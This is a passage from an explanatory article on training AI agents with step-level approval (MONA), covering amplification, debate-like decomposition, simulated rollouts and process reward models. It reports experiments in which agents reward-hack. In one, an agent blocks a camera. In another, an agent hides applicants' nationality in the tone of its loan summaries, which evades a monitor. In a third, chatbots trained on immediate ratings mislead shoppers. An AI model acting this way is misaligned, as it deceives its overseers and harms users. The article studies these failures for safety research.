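4. To score that answer, the rater can consult the agent again about something smaller, such as whether the invoicing program reads the records.

In practice the rater scores only a random sample of steps and answers, and a model trained on those scores predicts the rest. Early in training the agent is a poor assistant, so the rater gets little help, but the two improve together. Christiano expected this to continue until the available technology, rather than the rater's ability, limited the agent.

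The scheme works only if the questions keep getting smaller. If the rater passed each question on unchanged, the question would be passed on forever without anyone working on an answer.

### Training a fast agent on a slow team

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) presents a related training method called iterated amplification. A person answers a question by first asking the current agent a fixed number of sub-questions, reading each answer before asking the next. The agent then learns to give the person's final answer directly, without the sub-questions. In the next round, the person works with copies of the improved agent, so together they can answer harder questions, and the agent learns from those answers too. A second model learns to imitate how the person asks sub-questions and combines the answers, so the person has to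 do only a small share of the work.

Like iterated amplification, programs such as AlphaZero, which taught itself chess and Go, learn from a slower and stronger version of themselves. That version searches for winning moves, whereas iterated amplification has no external measure of success and relies only on how the person combines the answers. This suits step-level approval, because the team can judge how useful a step is for the rest of the task before anyone takes it.

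If the agent imitated the team perfectly in every round, it would eventually answer like a person who can consult copies of themselves, who can consult further copies, and so on. Christiano called this imaginary tree HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". Hubinger describes HCH as the result of imitation with unlimited data, model size and training time.

The Arbital entry *Humans consulting HCH* describes an approval-based variant called max-HCH, in which the agent looks for the output that will get the highest score from a person who can consult the same agent. Scores from the ideal tree of people would probably lead to better actions, but conventional training can't use them because the tree doesn't exist.

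Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, proposed recursive reward modelling, in which helper agents assist a user in judging another agent's results. To train an agent that writes fantasy novels, a user would get help from agents that summarise the plot, check the grammar and follow how the characters develop. Developers would use the user's verdicts on finished novels to train a reward model, and use that model to train the writing agent. Each helper has an easier job than the writing agent, and developers would train it in the same way, with simpler helpers if necessary.

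Leike and colleagues deliberately have the user evaluate results rather than individual actions. They argue that a user who scores the value of each action has to do the credit assignment, which limits the agent to roughly what the user knows how to do. Evaluating results avoids this limit, the approval ceiling, but gives up the protection that MONA offers.

| Method | What the person and the helpers produce | What the agent learns from it |
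|---|---|---|
| Approval-directed bootstrapping | A score for one proposed step or answer | To choose what will score highest |
| Iterated amplification, as tested in 2018 | An answer to a question | To give the same answer without the team |
| max-HCH | A score for one output | To find the output that scores highest |
| Recursive reward modelling | A verdict on a result | To act over the whole task so that the result scores well |

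A developer could adapt recursive reward modelling to MONA by asking the helpers about a proposed step and reinforcing that step only with its own score. The helpers need to be trained in the same way. Hubinger notes that an agent that learns to predict the person it assists, and cares about the effects of its answers, might give simpler and less useful answers to make that person easier to predict. The agent gains nothing from this if the developer scores each answer separately during training.

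### The arithmetic of a tree

Suppose a rater splits the question about a step into four, each helper splits their question into four more, and the same happens once again. The tree then has

1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85 judgements

If each is right 99% of the time, independently of the others, and the verdict needs all of them, it is right with probability

0.99⁸⁵ ≈ 0.43

A fourth level below the root would raise the total to 341 judgements and lower the probability of a correct final answer to about 3%. With 85 judgements, each helper would need to be right 99.94% of the time for the final answer to be right 95% of the time.

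Having more people look at each question helps a great deal, provided they make different mistakes. The times below assume two minutes per judgement.

| Arrangement | Verdict is right | Judgements per rated step | Working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person answers each question | 43% | 85 | 2 hours 50 minutes |
| A second person checks each answer and corrects nine mistakes in ten | 92% | 170 | 5 hours 40 minutes |
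| Three people vote on each question | 97% | 255 | 8 hours 30 minutes |
| Three people vote, but all three share half of their mistakes | 65% | 255 | 8 hours 30 minutes |

The last row is the most relevant to AI helpers, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Even the least time-consuming arrangement would take about 140 hours for a 50-step task.

But few real verdicts depend on every answer. Suppose a wrong answer makes the answer above it wrong a quarter of the time. Each level has four times as many questions as the one above, but a mistake there is a quarter as likely to reach the top, so each level adds about one percentage point to the chance of a wrong verdict. With the original 85 judgements, the verdict is right about 96% of the time. If a wrong answer makes the one above it wrong half the time, the verdict is right about 86% of the time. A rater may therefore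 gain as much by choosing questions whose answers back one another up as by hiring three times as many helpers. The stable arguments that prover-estimator debate requires limit the spread of errors in a similar way.

Iterated amplification reduces the number of human judgements differently. The rater asks four questions and the trained agent answers each immediately, so rating a step takes one human judgement and four model answers. But the errors remain, because each answer stands in for 21 judgements, and an agent that reproduced those judgements exactly, mistakes included, would be right only 81% of the time.

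Some errors may also spread more easily than the arithmetic assumes. Critics of HCH point out that a helper far down the tree could ignore the question and send up an urgent, persuasive message instead. The people above pass on what convinces them, so a large tree selects for persuasive messages whether or not they are true, even if everyone in it means well.

### Shuffles, novels and film reviews

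Christiano and colleagues tested iterated amplification on five artificial problems. In one, the agent sees a fixed way of shuffling 64 items and has to work out where an item ends up after repeating the shuffle, for example, 40 times. This question splits into two smaller ones: where the item is after 20 shuffles, and where an item that starts there ends up after 20 more.

The agent learned all five tasks almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers, though it used about twice the computation per question. Iterated amplification needed 6,000 to 24,000 examples of how to split a question and combine the results, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. Accuracy fell slightly with each extra level, because an answer at one level depends on several correct answers from the level below.

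These results show that training can be stable even though the agent learns from a team that includes itself. As Christiano and colleagues acknowledge, they don't show that people can split real problems, because a hand-written algorithm did all the splitting.

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021), an OpenAI team trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise whole novels. A program cut each book into about 200 passages. The model summarised each passage, then summarised groups of those summaries, and continued until one summary covered the book. Human raters compared pairs of summaries at every level, looking only at the text the model had been given at that point. As in myopic training, the model was trained on each summary's own score, and no reward passed from one summary to another.

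Splitting the task saved a lot of labour, since reading a book took a rater more than 12 hours and summarising it took another hour, over 50 times as long as one of the smaller tasks. But the model summaries were on average much worse than human ones, and they often read like lists of events. On 40 popular books from 2020, people who had read them gave a score of 6 out of 7 to just over 5% of the best model's summaries and 5 out of 7 to just over 15%.

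Scores for whole books were also lower than scores for any of the separate tasks, because mistakes from every level ended up in the final summary. Training on the upper levels did not help, since a model trained only on the first small part of each tree did about as well as one trained on the whole tree.

Splitting the task caused some of the mistakes. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, somebody asks for the heroine's hand. The model saw only that passage and reported a marriage proposal, but the rest of the chapter makes clear that it was an invitation to dance. Wu and colleagues expect similar trouble with mysteries, where an early detail turns out to matter only much later, and with resentment that builds through hints too small for any chapter summary to include.

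Of these cases, the mystery is the most similar to step-level approval. A rater who sees only chapter 3 can tell whether a summary of it is accurate, but can't reward the summary for keeping the detail that solves the murder without knowing what happens later in the book.

Wu and colleagues suggest letting raters go back to the original text when a summary looks confusing, using the lower-level summaries as an aid. They didn't try it, partly because their models could read only 2,048 tokens at a time. Current models can read a whole novel at once, so a new version of the experiment would not need to hide so much from the helpers.

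Ought (2020) tested whether people who each see one piece of an argument can together judge the whole. An expert read a review by the film critic Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false. The expert then supported the claim with sub-claims and short quotations, and a second expert added quotations against it. Each judge saw a single step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to hold. The method accepted a claim only if every step passed.

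| What the judges worked from | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| The claim split into sub-claims, with quotations | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

Ought chose the cut-offs for each row after seeing the data, aiming to accept few false claims. Other reasonable cut-offs reduced the accuracy in the last row to 59% or 55%. The data don't show whether sub-claims were better than quotations alone. Judges disagreed widely about the same step, and the split version took about 32 judgements per one-page review.

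With looser cut-offs, the method wrongly accepted nine claims, and in eight of these cases the judges overlooked that key evidence was missing. One claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The quotations called the activists "kids" and "brats", but the review used these words for immature adults, one of them a college graduate. The clues were scattered through the review, and no short quotation could correct the impression. Some true claims failed for a similar reason. A whole paragraph could show that the critic admired a film even though no single sentence did.

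Splitting a question can also make the rater worse at catching mistakes if one model both chooses the parts and answers most of them, as Gemini did in the study by Shi and colleagues.

### Does the long-run worth of a step divide?

None of these experiments had people split a forecast into parts. For step-level approval, the parts would have to combine into an estimate of how a step will affect everything that follows.

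Christiano and colleagues sketch how a rater might compare two designs for a city's transport system without waiting ten years to see which works better. The rater asks about usefulness, cost and risks. The cost question leads to one about construction, which leads to a search for comparable projects and what they cost. The usefulness question leads to current passenger numbers and how they have changed. Near the bottom of this tree of questions, much of the forecast has turned into questions about the past and present, which a helper can answer without understanding the whole plan.

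Tasks divide well when people already understand how the parts fit together. Ought gives the example of the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers expected to work because they understood the deployment plan and were familiar with the modules. A literature review on iron supplements also divides well. One helper can check whether a trial was randomised and another whether its participants resemble the reader, and neither needs to know the final recommendation.

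The crashing program is harder. Rewriting the component was worth 10 if the agent did it well and 2 if it botched the job, while the safer repair was worth 6. Suppose the rewrite has five parts, and five helpers each report a 90% chance that theirs will succeed. If the parts succeed or fail independently and all have to work, the chance of success is 59%, and the rewrite is worth

0.59 × 10 + 0.41 × 2 ≈ 6.7

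This makes the rewrite slightly better than the repair. If each part's true chance of success is 80%, the rewrite is worth only about 4.6 and the repair is clearly better. If the parts all depend on one design decision and succeed or fail together, the original 90% applies to the whole rewrite, which is then worth 9.2.

So a modest error by each helper, or a wrong assumption about how the parts are connected, changes the score greatly. The rater can ask another helper whether the parts are likely to fail together, but that helper must look at all five and may need the overall understanding that splitting was supposed to replace. Byrnes's aeroplane email raises the same problem because its value depends on the whole history of the project.

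Leaving out a question can do more damage than answering one badly. Leike and colleagues warn that the agent may push any neglected aspect of a task in an undesirable direction. For example, if nobody asks whether a faster checkout page still works for blind customers, the agent gains nothing by keeping it usable for them. They suggest having one agent propose the list of questions and another look for omissions. They also suggest judging the list by real-world results, but this would make approval depend on outcomes again.

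Some insights may be impossible to split into easier steps. Hubinger notes that imitating a tree of people would not be enough if difficult problems need flashes of intuition that the tree can't reproduce. Christiano once guessed that a tree with ten levels, in which each person has one day and can ask ten questions, could get roughly from knowing no calculus to general relativity, using about 1.1 billion days of work. A sceptical reader replied that one day isn't enough to become fluent in calculus. People in the tree could pass notes to each other, but each would have to use ideas they had only just learned.

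### What the proponents reply

Christiano and colleagues argue that splitting a question doesn't have to be efficient. If ten copies of an agent working with a person do even 10% better than one copy, the agent can learn from the result, and the next round starts with a better agent. The copies can work one after another, so a task doesn't have to divide into parts that can be done at the same time. Human organisations often outperform individuals despite career concerns and rivalries, which the copies don't have.

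This answers the complaint about waste well, but the complaint about missing context less well. Small gains in each round add up only if splitting still helps at the next level of difficulty. Training on the upper levels of the book summaries brought no improvement, so splitting may stop helping as tasks get harder.

Their second reply is that the trained agent doesn't have to split the problem up itself. Training uses the split only to produce answers, and the agent may find its own way to treat the problem as a whole, which would make it faster and perhaps more perceptive than the team. But if the agent is trained to imitate the team, it gains nothing from an insight that leads to a different answer.

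Approval is more forgiving in this respect, because the team only has to recognise a good step. Suppose an agent proposes to prove a theorem using three lemmas. Choosing the lemmas may take an insight that no tree of people would have had. Once the agent has written them down, one helper can check whether they imply the theorem, and others can look for counterexamples to each. These checks may not show that the lemmas are provable, but they can justify a higher score than the rater would give at first sight.

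This works less well for an unusual business plan or a new kind of software design. The helpers can still check whether the plan is consistent and its factual claims are true. But if there are no comparable projects to look up, even the smallest questions in the tree are still forecasts.

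## Can simulated futures and lookahead search supply the foresight?

A rater who has split a hard question into smaller ones may still have to predict what a proposed step will lead to. Simulation replaces some of that guesswork with rollouts, which are simulated continuations of the task from that step. Since nothing has happened in the real world yet, simulation looks like a way to get foresight without outcome reward.

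How much a rater can trust a rollout depends on what it simulates. A chess program has the exact rules, so every position it generates could occur in a real game. For a website or a company's software, there is usually only a world model, a learned model that predicts what will follow an action. In a conversation, the simulation has to predict how a person will react, possibly to words the agent chose for their effect on that person.

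### Search when the rules are exact

Suppose a chess program judges positions by counting pieces, with 3 points for a knight and 9 for a queen. It rejects a move that gives up a knight, because its count falls by 3. If it looks a few moves further and finds that every reply loses the opponent's queen, it can credit the first move with a net gain of 9 − 3 = 6 points. The program still only counts pieces, but it now counts them in a later position, where the benefit of the sacrifice is visible.

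AlphaZero does this with a neural network that suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. A search tries continuations and combines the estimates. The network then learns to predict the search's choice of move and the final result of the game, which makes the next search stronger. The simulated positions contain no errors, and some lines of play reach the end of the game, where the score is certain.

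However, search improves a judgement only by the standard used to score the final outcomes. This does no harm in Go, because the rules define winning exactly. The box-pushing game Camera Dropbox also has exact rules, but a complete search on its observed reward would select a plan that blocks the camera. The noise-free approval that kept the MONA agent from blocking it came from the same kind of search on the intended reward.

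### The loan experiment

Farquhar and colleagues saw a subtler hack in their loan experiment, where the agent hid applicants' nationality in the tone of its summaries. A program generated applications for $5,000 loans, giving each applicant's age, gender, income, expenses, occupation, education and nationality. At first, the correct decision was to accept anyone whose income exceeded their expenses. The researchers then reversed a random 30% of the decisions and made applicants Welsh if the resulting decision was to accept and English if it was to reject. As a result, nationality matched the correct decision every time, while cash flow matched it only 70% of the time.

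The agent, a version of Gemini 1.5 Flash, summarised each application and then decided from the summary alone. A correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so an agent that relied on cash flow could average

0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.4

A score clearly above 0.4 meant that nationality had influenced the decision.

A frozen copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash, serving as a monitor, read everything the agent wrote in the first step and rated from 0 to 10 how much the text discussed or hinted at nationality. Each point lowered the agent's reward by 0.1. As in the test-writing experiment, both kinds of training used the same scores, but only ordinary training let the reward for the second step influence what the agent learned to do in the first.

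Over five random seeds, the ordinary agent scored well above 0.4, and the MONA agent scored roughly 0.4. The monitor rarely penalized either agent, with penalties below 0.002 out of a possible 1. The researchers then changed only the nationality in each application, leaving the correct decision the same. The ordinary agent's score fell sharply, while the MONA agent's barely changed, so only the ordinary agent was relying on nationality.

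In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's score, so that mentioning nationality earned a reward. The ordinary agent still didn't mention it, and still passed it on through tone. The researchers think the model was already unlikely to mention nationality before this training. The incentive for the hidden signal therefore came from the reward for the later decision, and removing the monitor would not have removed that incentive.

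### When a frozen model finishes the task

The monitor checked for one fault and gave no credit for a useful summary. To reward usefulness, Farquhar and colleagues tried approval based on rollouts. A frozen model read each summary and made the loan decision, and the reward for that decision became the summary's approval score. Training was still myopic because the agent's own later decision had no effect on that score.

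The hack came back. When the researchers changed the applicants' nationality, the results again showed that it was influencing the decisions.

Freezing the second model does prevent one kind of cooperation. In ordinary training, the agent that writes the summary also learns to read it, so the two steps can develop a private code. A frozen reader can't learn a code, but it already reacts to tone. Suppose it accepts 50% of applicants after a neutral summary, 80% after a favourable one and 20% after an unfavourable one (these numbers are invented). If the correct decision is to accept, a neutral summary earns 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 on average and a favourable one earns 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If the correct decision is to reject, an unfavourable summary earns 0.6. The agent can see the nationality, which always reveals the correct decision, so training teaches it to match the tone to the nationality. This works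 because the summary affects its own approval through the simulated decision:

summary → frozen model's decision → reward → approval of the summary

The ordinary agent's hack seems to have started the same way. Farquhar and colleagues gave its summaries to a frozen model throughout training and compared that model's reward with the agent's own. At first the gap was small, so the agent was mainly exploiting reactions the original model already had. By the end, the agent had learned to read its own signals, so about half of its reward depended on the agent, rather than the frozen model, making the decision.

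No person read the simulated decisions, and reading them might not have helped. A rater would have seen an ordinary-looking summary followed by a decision that was correct according to the data. Running the same application twice with different nationalities exposed the trick, but a rater would think to do that only if they already suspected nationality mattered.

### Step labels from rollouts

Scoring a step by finishing the task from it is common in mathematics. *Towards Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a survey, lists repeated simulation among the most widely used ways to label steps automatically. *Math-Shepherd* (2023) defines the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. A model called the completer finishes the solution from that step several times, and if six of eight attempts reach the correct answer, the step scores 0.75. The method needs an answer key but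 no human judgement of the steps.

Later work reduced the computation needed to produce the labels. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) searches for the first error by repeatedly halving the solution. If no rollout from the midpoint succeeds, the error is probably in the first half. A 16-line solution takes about four rounds of rollouts this way instead of 16. *From Static to Dynamic* (2025) replaces the fixed sampling procedure with an adaptive one.

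The labels are fairly accurate on easy problems. *SPARE* (2025) reports 87.3% accuracy for rollout labels on school-level word problems, based on 30 human-labelled examples, and 87.5% for its own method, which compares each step with a reference solution. *SCAN* (2025) attributes errors in rollout labels mainly to the completer's limitations. A strong completer may recover from a wrong step, and a weak one may fail after a correct step. If the completer succeeds only 20% of the time from a correct step, there is about a 17% chance that all eight rollouts will fail (0.8⁸ ≈ 0.17) and make the step look wrong.

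Farquhar and colleagues cite Math-Shepherd among the methods that MONA's rule against using outcomes excludes. In mathematics, where a correct answer key is hard to exploit, this exclusion probably does more harm than good. The rule matters more elsewhere. In the test-writing experiment, for example, if a developer scored each set of tests by how many of a frozen model's programs passed it, ten copies of one easy test would score higher than a thorough set.

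### World models in place of the environment

Many steps can't be tried out first because, as *R-WoM* (2025) notes, actions on a computer are often irreversible or hard to undo. In its method, a world model simulates several steps ahead for each candidate action, and a reward function scores the simulated result. *How To Train Your World Model* (2026) uses one-step lookahead. A language model proposes several actions, a world model predicts what the agent would see after each, and the language model scores those predictions from 1 to 10. The agent then takes the highest-scoring action.

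Those methods help a trained agent choose its next action. Other work uses simulated consequences to train the agent, which is closer to approval. In *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026), a robot controller generates a picture of what should happen along with the movements to achieve it. A frozen world model predicts what those movements would do, and the controller earns more reward when the picture matches this prediction and the result is close to the goal.

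*Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) describes two methods that use a frozen language model's predictions of machine-learning experiment results as rewards. Both methods correct the predictions using real runs. One adds the real results of a few top-rated proposals to the records the predictor uses. This makes the predictor more accurate, but it also lets the outcomes of the agent's own proposals influence later scores, as happens when a rater keeps learning from an attack detector that the agent can fool.

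World models have improved, but their errors still accumulate. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), training raised the share of computer responses the model predicted correctly from 69.9% to 78.3% on a set of command-line tasks. If errors were independent, the chance of predicting ten responses in a row correctly would rise from about 3% to 9%. A single prediction can still be valuable when it comes with a reason. In one task, the trained model correctly predicted that changing a mail server's routing settings would not be enough. Its reason, which a rater could check in the manual, was that the server rejects unknown recipients before it looks at routing.

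A world model may also be worst at predicting the steps that most need checking. *MLE-World* (2026), which trains a model to predict the output of machine-learning programs, points out that a model trained only on successful runs is least accurate on programs with bugs. It therefore includes failed runs in its training data.

Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove a more general limit in *Predict the Reward, Not the World*: no way of using a simulated result can beat the best possible decision based on the task and the proposal alone. The model computes the result from those two things, which the rater could also see, so the simulation adds no evidence. A small trial run would add evidence, but its result would be a real outcome rather than a simulated one.

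Chess search has the same limit, yet it helps enormously, because nobody can see at a glance everything a position implies. Simulation is useful when the rater has the relevant facts but can't work out what follows from them. It can't supply a missing fact, such as whether a particular customer will reply to an email.

Lee and colleagues also compared ways of predicting which of two machine-learning programs would score higher. General-purpose language models chose correctly 53–62% of the time. A model trained on the results of 5,000 pairs chose correctly on 79.4% of 12,438 new pairs, or 71.5% when neither program had appeared in training. The difference matters because each comparison in a search is another chance for error. In an idealised calculation, a judge that is 61.5% accurate needs 907 candidates to do as well as one that is 79.4% accurate does with eight.

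However, the better predictor's accuracy comes from training on real outcomes, so it has the same risk as any other helper trained on a flawed score.

An agent that trains against a world model can also learn to exploit its mistakes. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a world model exploitable if there are two policies, A and B, such that

value in the model: A > B
value in reality: B > A

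The paper proves that, for sufficiently large sets of policies, a model that rates some policies as equal when one is better must also reverse the order of at least one other pair, unless it rates every policy the same. This doesn't mean that training will find a reversed pair, or that the mistake will cause a large loss. The paper also derives a "safe horizon", a limit on how far ahead the agent can plan while keeping the possible loss below a chosen level.

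### Simulated people

Several projects simulate the user of a chatbot. *CollabLLM* (2025) scores a reply by continuing the conversation for a few turns, with a language model playing the user. *From Myopic Selection to Long-Horizon Awareness* (2026) searches a tree of simulated conversations to decide which of several models should answer next. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), the simulated user also rates each of the chatbot's turns.

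A simulated user may sound real without reacting as a real person would. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) trains simulators to write messages that a judge can't distinguish from the real user's. The training made their messages more human-like, but the judge is a language model with its own biases. A developer who wants to know whether advice would mislead people needs a simulator that would be misled by the same advice.

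*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), short for Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, uses simulated consequences to make chatbots more honest. The value of advice depends on what people do with it, so anyone who rates it immediately has to predict the result. That prediction relies on what the chatbot told them, so the chatbot can earn a better rating by making them too optimistic.

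Liang and colleagues built three tasks in which a chatbot helps someone choose a product, a restaurant or an online course. The chatbot knows the features of three options, while the customer has to ask about them. Each customer has a firm requirement, such as 8K resolution for a television. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying something that doesn't meet the requirement scores −1. A suitable purchase scores the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so someone who pays $1,000 when $800 would have been enough gets 0.8.

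A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer and compared pairs of conversations. Some chatbots trained on comparisons made immediately after the customer's decision, and others on comparisons made after the customer had also learned whether the purchase met the requirement. Each task used 10,000 training comparisons.

With immediate feedback, one shopping chatbot reached an average satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the average value of its customers' decisions was −0.71. Using simulated consequences instead lowered satisfaction to 0.41 but raised the average value to 0.18. The method still worked when the chatbot's own, smaller model predicted the consequences, giving an average value of 0.12.

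The researchers then asked 200 people to shop with the help of one of two trained chatbots, in ten scenarios:

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with simulated consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction right after the decision (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the consequences (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

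People were about equally satisfied with the chatbots at first, so immediate ratings would not have shown which was better. This is strong evidence that rating advice immediately can reward deception, and that showing consequences can reduce it. However, the participants tested the finished chatbots and did not provide the training feedback. In a separate check, the language model's preferences matched the majority preference of human participants in all ten scenarios.

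Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their method can still encourage a chatbot to hide information about options the customer didn't choose. In one example, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained with simulated consequences told them that only the $950 model had this feature, although a $770 model had it too. The simulated customer would learn that the $950 dishwasher had adjustable racks, but not that a cheaper one did as well.

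### Hindsight or foresight?

Liang and colleagues argue that simulated hindsight is safer than a rater's own prediction because the chatbot can't influence the facts in the simulation. Even if the world model is inaccurate, its errors don't depend on what the chatbot said, so the chatbot has no incentive to increase them. Farquhar and colleagues object that hindsight reduces flattery, a single-step problem, at the risk of multi-step hacks.

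The two sets of results are compatible. In the shop, nothing the chatbot said could change whether the television had 8K resolution, and the designers wanted customers to get what they needed. In the loan task, the frozen model's decision depended on the agent's wording, and the score rewarded decisions that the designers didn't want. The shopping task also covers only one short conversation and one purchase, so it gives little evidence about long plans.

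The theory behind each method points to a different length of simulation. Liang and colleagues prove that a rater who sees N steps of consequences can misjudge the difference between two policies by at most

γᴺ⁺¹ × (highest reward − lowest reward) ÷ (1 − γ)

With γ at 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the limit is about 3.1 after 10 steps and 0.05 after 50, so longer simulations are better if they are accurate. If they are inaccurate, longer simulations give the agent more errors to exploit, and if the final score is flawed, they leave room for longer hacks.

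Simulated hindsight therefore seems most suitable when the important consequence is a fact the agent can't influence. It is much less suitable for an agent that spends weeks on a software project, because nearly everything in the simulated future depends on what the agent has done, and the final score may miss what matters.

### A simulated future that the rater must endorse

A rater could also use a simulation as an argument instead of a measurement. They would read the simulated continuation, check why each stage follows from the last, and approve the step only if they understood and endorsed the route, however high the final score. This fits MONA's requirement that an agent's foresight come from plans a person can understand.

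Such a design might raise the approval ceiling considerably. A rater who could read likely continuations of AlphaGo's move 37 might have understood it in time to approve it. A rater could likewise use a simulated rewrite of the crashing component to see how each part would work and check whether the plan was sound.

The loan experiment shows the weakness of this design, since a harmless-looking continuation can contain a signal the rater doesn't notice. Developers could vary details that should make no difference, such as nationality, and check whether the result changes. They could also withhold the agent's explanation from the simulator so that persuasive wording can't influence the forecast. That would not have helped in the loan task, because the agent's work was the wording itself.

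A more cautious rule would let a simulation lower a step's score but never raise it. The agent could then gain nothing from an overly optimistic simulation. For the crashing program, a simulation could expose the fake fix, but it could not help the rewrite get approved.

No published experiment appears to have tested any of these designs as approval for a MONA agent. RLHS comes closest, because its raters saw simulated consequences before giving feedback. But they judged a completed conversation and didn't have to understand or endorse a plan. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* tests several sources of approval, but none in which a rater reads a simulated future. The loan task would be a good first test, since researchers already know that unread rollouts bring the hack back there.

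## What happens when a trained model gives the approval?

A rater who consults assistants, judges debates or reads simulated futures works slowly, and training needs far more ratings than such a rater can supply. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1-Zero for 10,400 updates on 512 answers each, or about 5.3 million answers. If each answer had ten steps and a person took one minute per step, scoring them all would take nearly 900,000 hours, or more than 400 working years. In practice, a trained model usually has to give the ratings instead.

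### From careful judgements to cheap scores

Developers first collect a limited number of expensive judgements of individual steps. They then train a model to predict the judgement from the task, the work so far and the proposed step. Finally, they train the agent on the model's scores. A model that scores the steps of a solution is called a process reward model.

Some foresight can be lost before this training starts, because of what raters are asked. Most process reward models predict whether a step is correct, but a correct step may be useless. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) asked people to label a step in a mathematical solution as positive if it was sound and made progress, and neutral if it was sound but made none. In an early phase, people labelled several candidates for each next step, and the solution continued from a random positive one,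 or from a neutral one if none was positive. Solutions often got stuck in long runs of neutral steps. Yet the model was best at picking out correct solutions when the researchers counted neutral steps as positive, which discards the information about progress. Under the labelling rules in *VersaPRM* (2025), a logical step is acceptable even if it leads in the wrong direction. An agent debugging a crash could then get full marks for restating the error message.

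The model's approval reflects even less foresight when the model sees the proposed step but not the evidence behind the verdict. Suppose a debate shows that an online shop could not undo a database change because its log goes back only three days. A model that never reads the log has to guess the verdict from the proposal.

Ordinary accuracy figures can hide this loss. If 50 of 5,000 labelled steps are ambitious rewrites that a careful rater found worthwhile, a model that gives all 50 a low score and gets everything else right still agrees with the rater 99% of the time. But an agent trained on that model's scores will not learn to propose those rewrites, which may be the steps that justified paying for a careful rater.

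### Learned approval in Camera Dropbox

Nathan Heath, an independent researcher, tested trained raters in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, using the box-pushing game in which an agent can block a camera to score twice. The study's software offers five kinds of approval. The first is exact approval, calculated from the intended behaviour. The second adds random noise to the exact approval, and the third distorts it. The fourth uses two simple classifiers, one estimating the probability that a step belongs to intended behaviour and the other the probability that it belongs to a hack, and subtracts the second probability from the first. The fifth does the same after calibrating the probabilities to match how often each kind of behaviour occurs.

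The classifiers learned from 512 or 2,048 examples. The best run with learned approval used calibration and the smaller set:

| | Ordinary training | MONA with exact approval | MONA with the best learned approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacked the reward | 91.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Did the job as intended | 7.7% | 99.9% | 11.9% |
| Training steps | about 1 million | about 1 million | 1,536 |

The first two columns come from data that Farquhar and colleagues released. The new runs were all short (768 to 3,072 training steps), and most used a single random seed. They also cover only one small gridworld, so they are weak evidence of how learned approval would work elsewhere.

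The absence of hacking is weak evidence of safety because, as Heath points out, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. This agent could hardly do anything. Its average score on the intended reward was −0.363, while an agent that wasted all 50 moves would lose 0.5 in step penalties. The classifiers may have given too weak a signal to teach any behaviour.

Longer training might fix this, but the problem may also come from the form of the approval. Exact approval rises as the agent gets closer to finishing the job, whereas the classifiers' approval only measures which kind of behaviour a step resembles. Walking up to a box is part of both the intended behaviour and the hack, so the two probabilities could cancel out and leave the agent with no guidance. A million-step run could end in success, continued failure or a return of the hack.

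### Step scores and final answers in mathematics

Researchers have compared step scores with outcome reward most thoroughly in mathematics, where answer keys make results easy to measure. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) used school word problems. Annotators compared 1,560 model-written solutions with correct ones and marked the first major mistake in each, which gave 9,856 step labels. One rating model learned from these labels, while another learned only from final answers to predict, after each step, whether the solution would reach the correct answer.

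Training with step labels was myopic. At each step, the agent produced 96 candidates and continued from the one with the highest score. It then learned to imitate the chosen steps. In the outcome-based versions, the researchers selected whole solutions, so a good ending also reinforced the steps before it.

| Training, starting from human solutions | Did the ending affect earlier steps? | Wrong answers, single attempt | Wrong answers, rating model choosing among 96 attempts | Faulty reasoning behind correct answers, after that choice |
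|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | No | 41.1% | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Imitation, then solutions with correct answers | Yes | 35.0% | 14.2% | 3.7% |
| Imitation, then solutions chosen by the outcome-trained model | Yes | 31.2% | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then steps chosen by the step-trained model | No | 34.4% | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Myopic training did 3.2 percentage points worse than the best outcome-based version on single attempts, and almost as well when a rating model chose among many attempts. This is encouraging for step-level approval, but it is not a clean test of MONA, because there were so few step labels that the researchers started the step-trained model from the outcome-trained one, and because the annotators could see a correct solution. School problems also rarely need a step whose value is hard to recognise.

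When the researchers trained an agent on final answers alone, it got about as many answers right as an agent that imitated human solutions, but its reasoning was less sound. Without any rating model, 19.8% of its correct answers rested on faulty reasoning, compared with 11.4% for the imitating agent. One solution stated that "there are 2 days in a day" and still reached the right number of face masks.

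The outcome-trained model's ratings matched human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step was easier for the model than working out the answer. They warn that this may not hold outside mathematics. Wrong steps in mathematics usually lead to a wrong answer, but in other tasks an undesirable step, such as manipulating a user, can improve the measured outcome.

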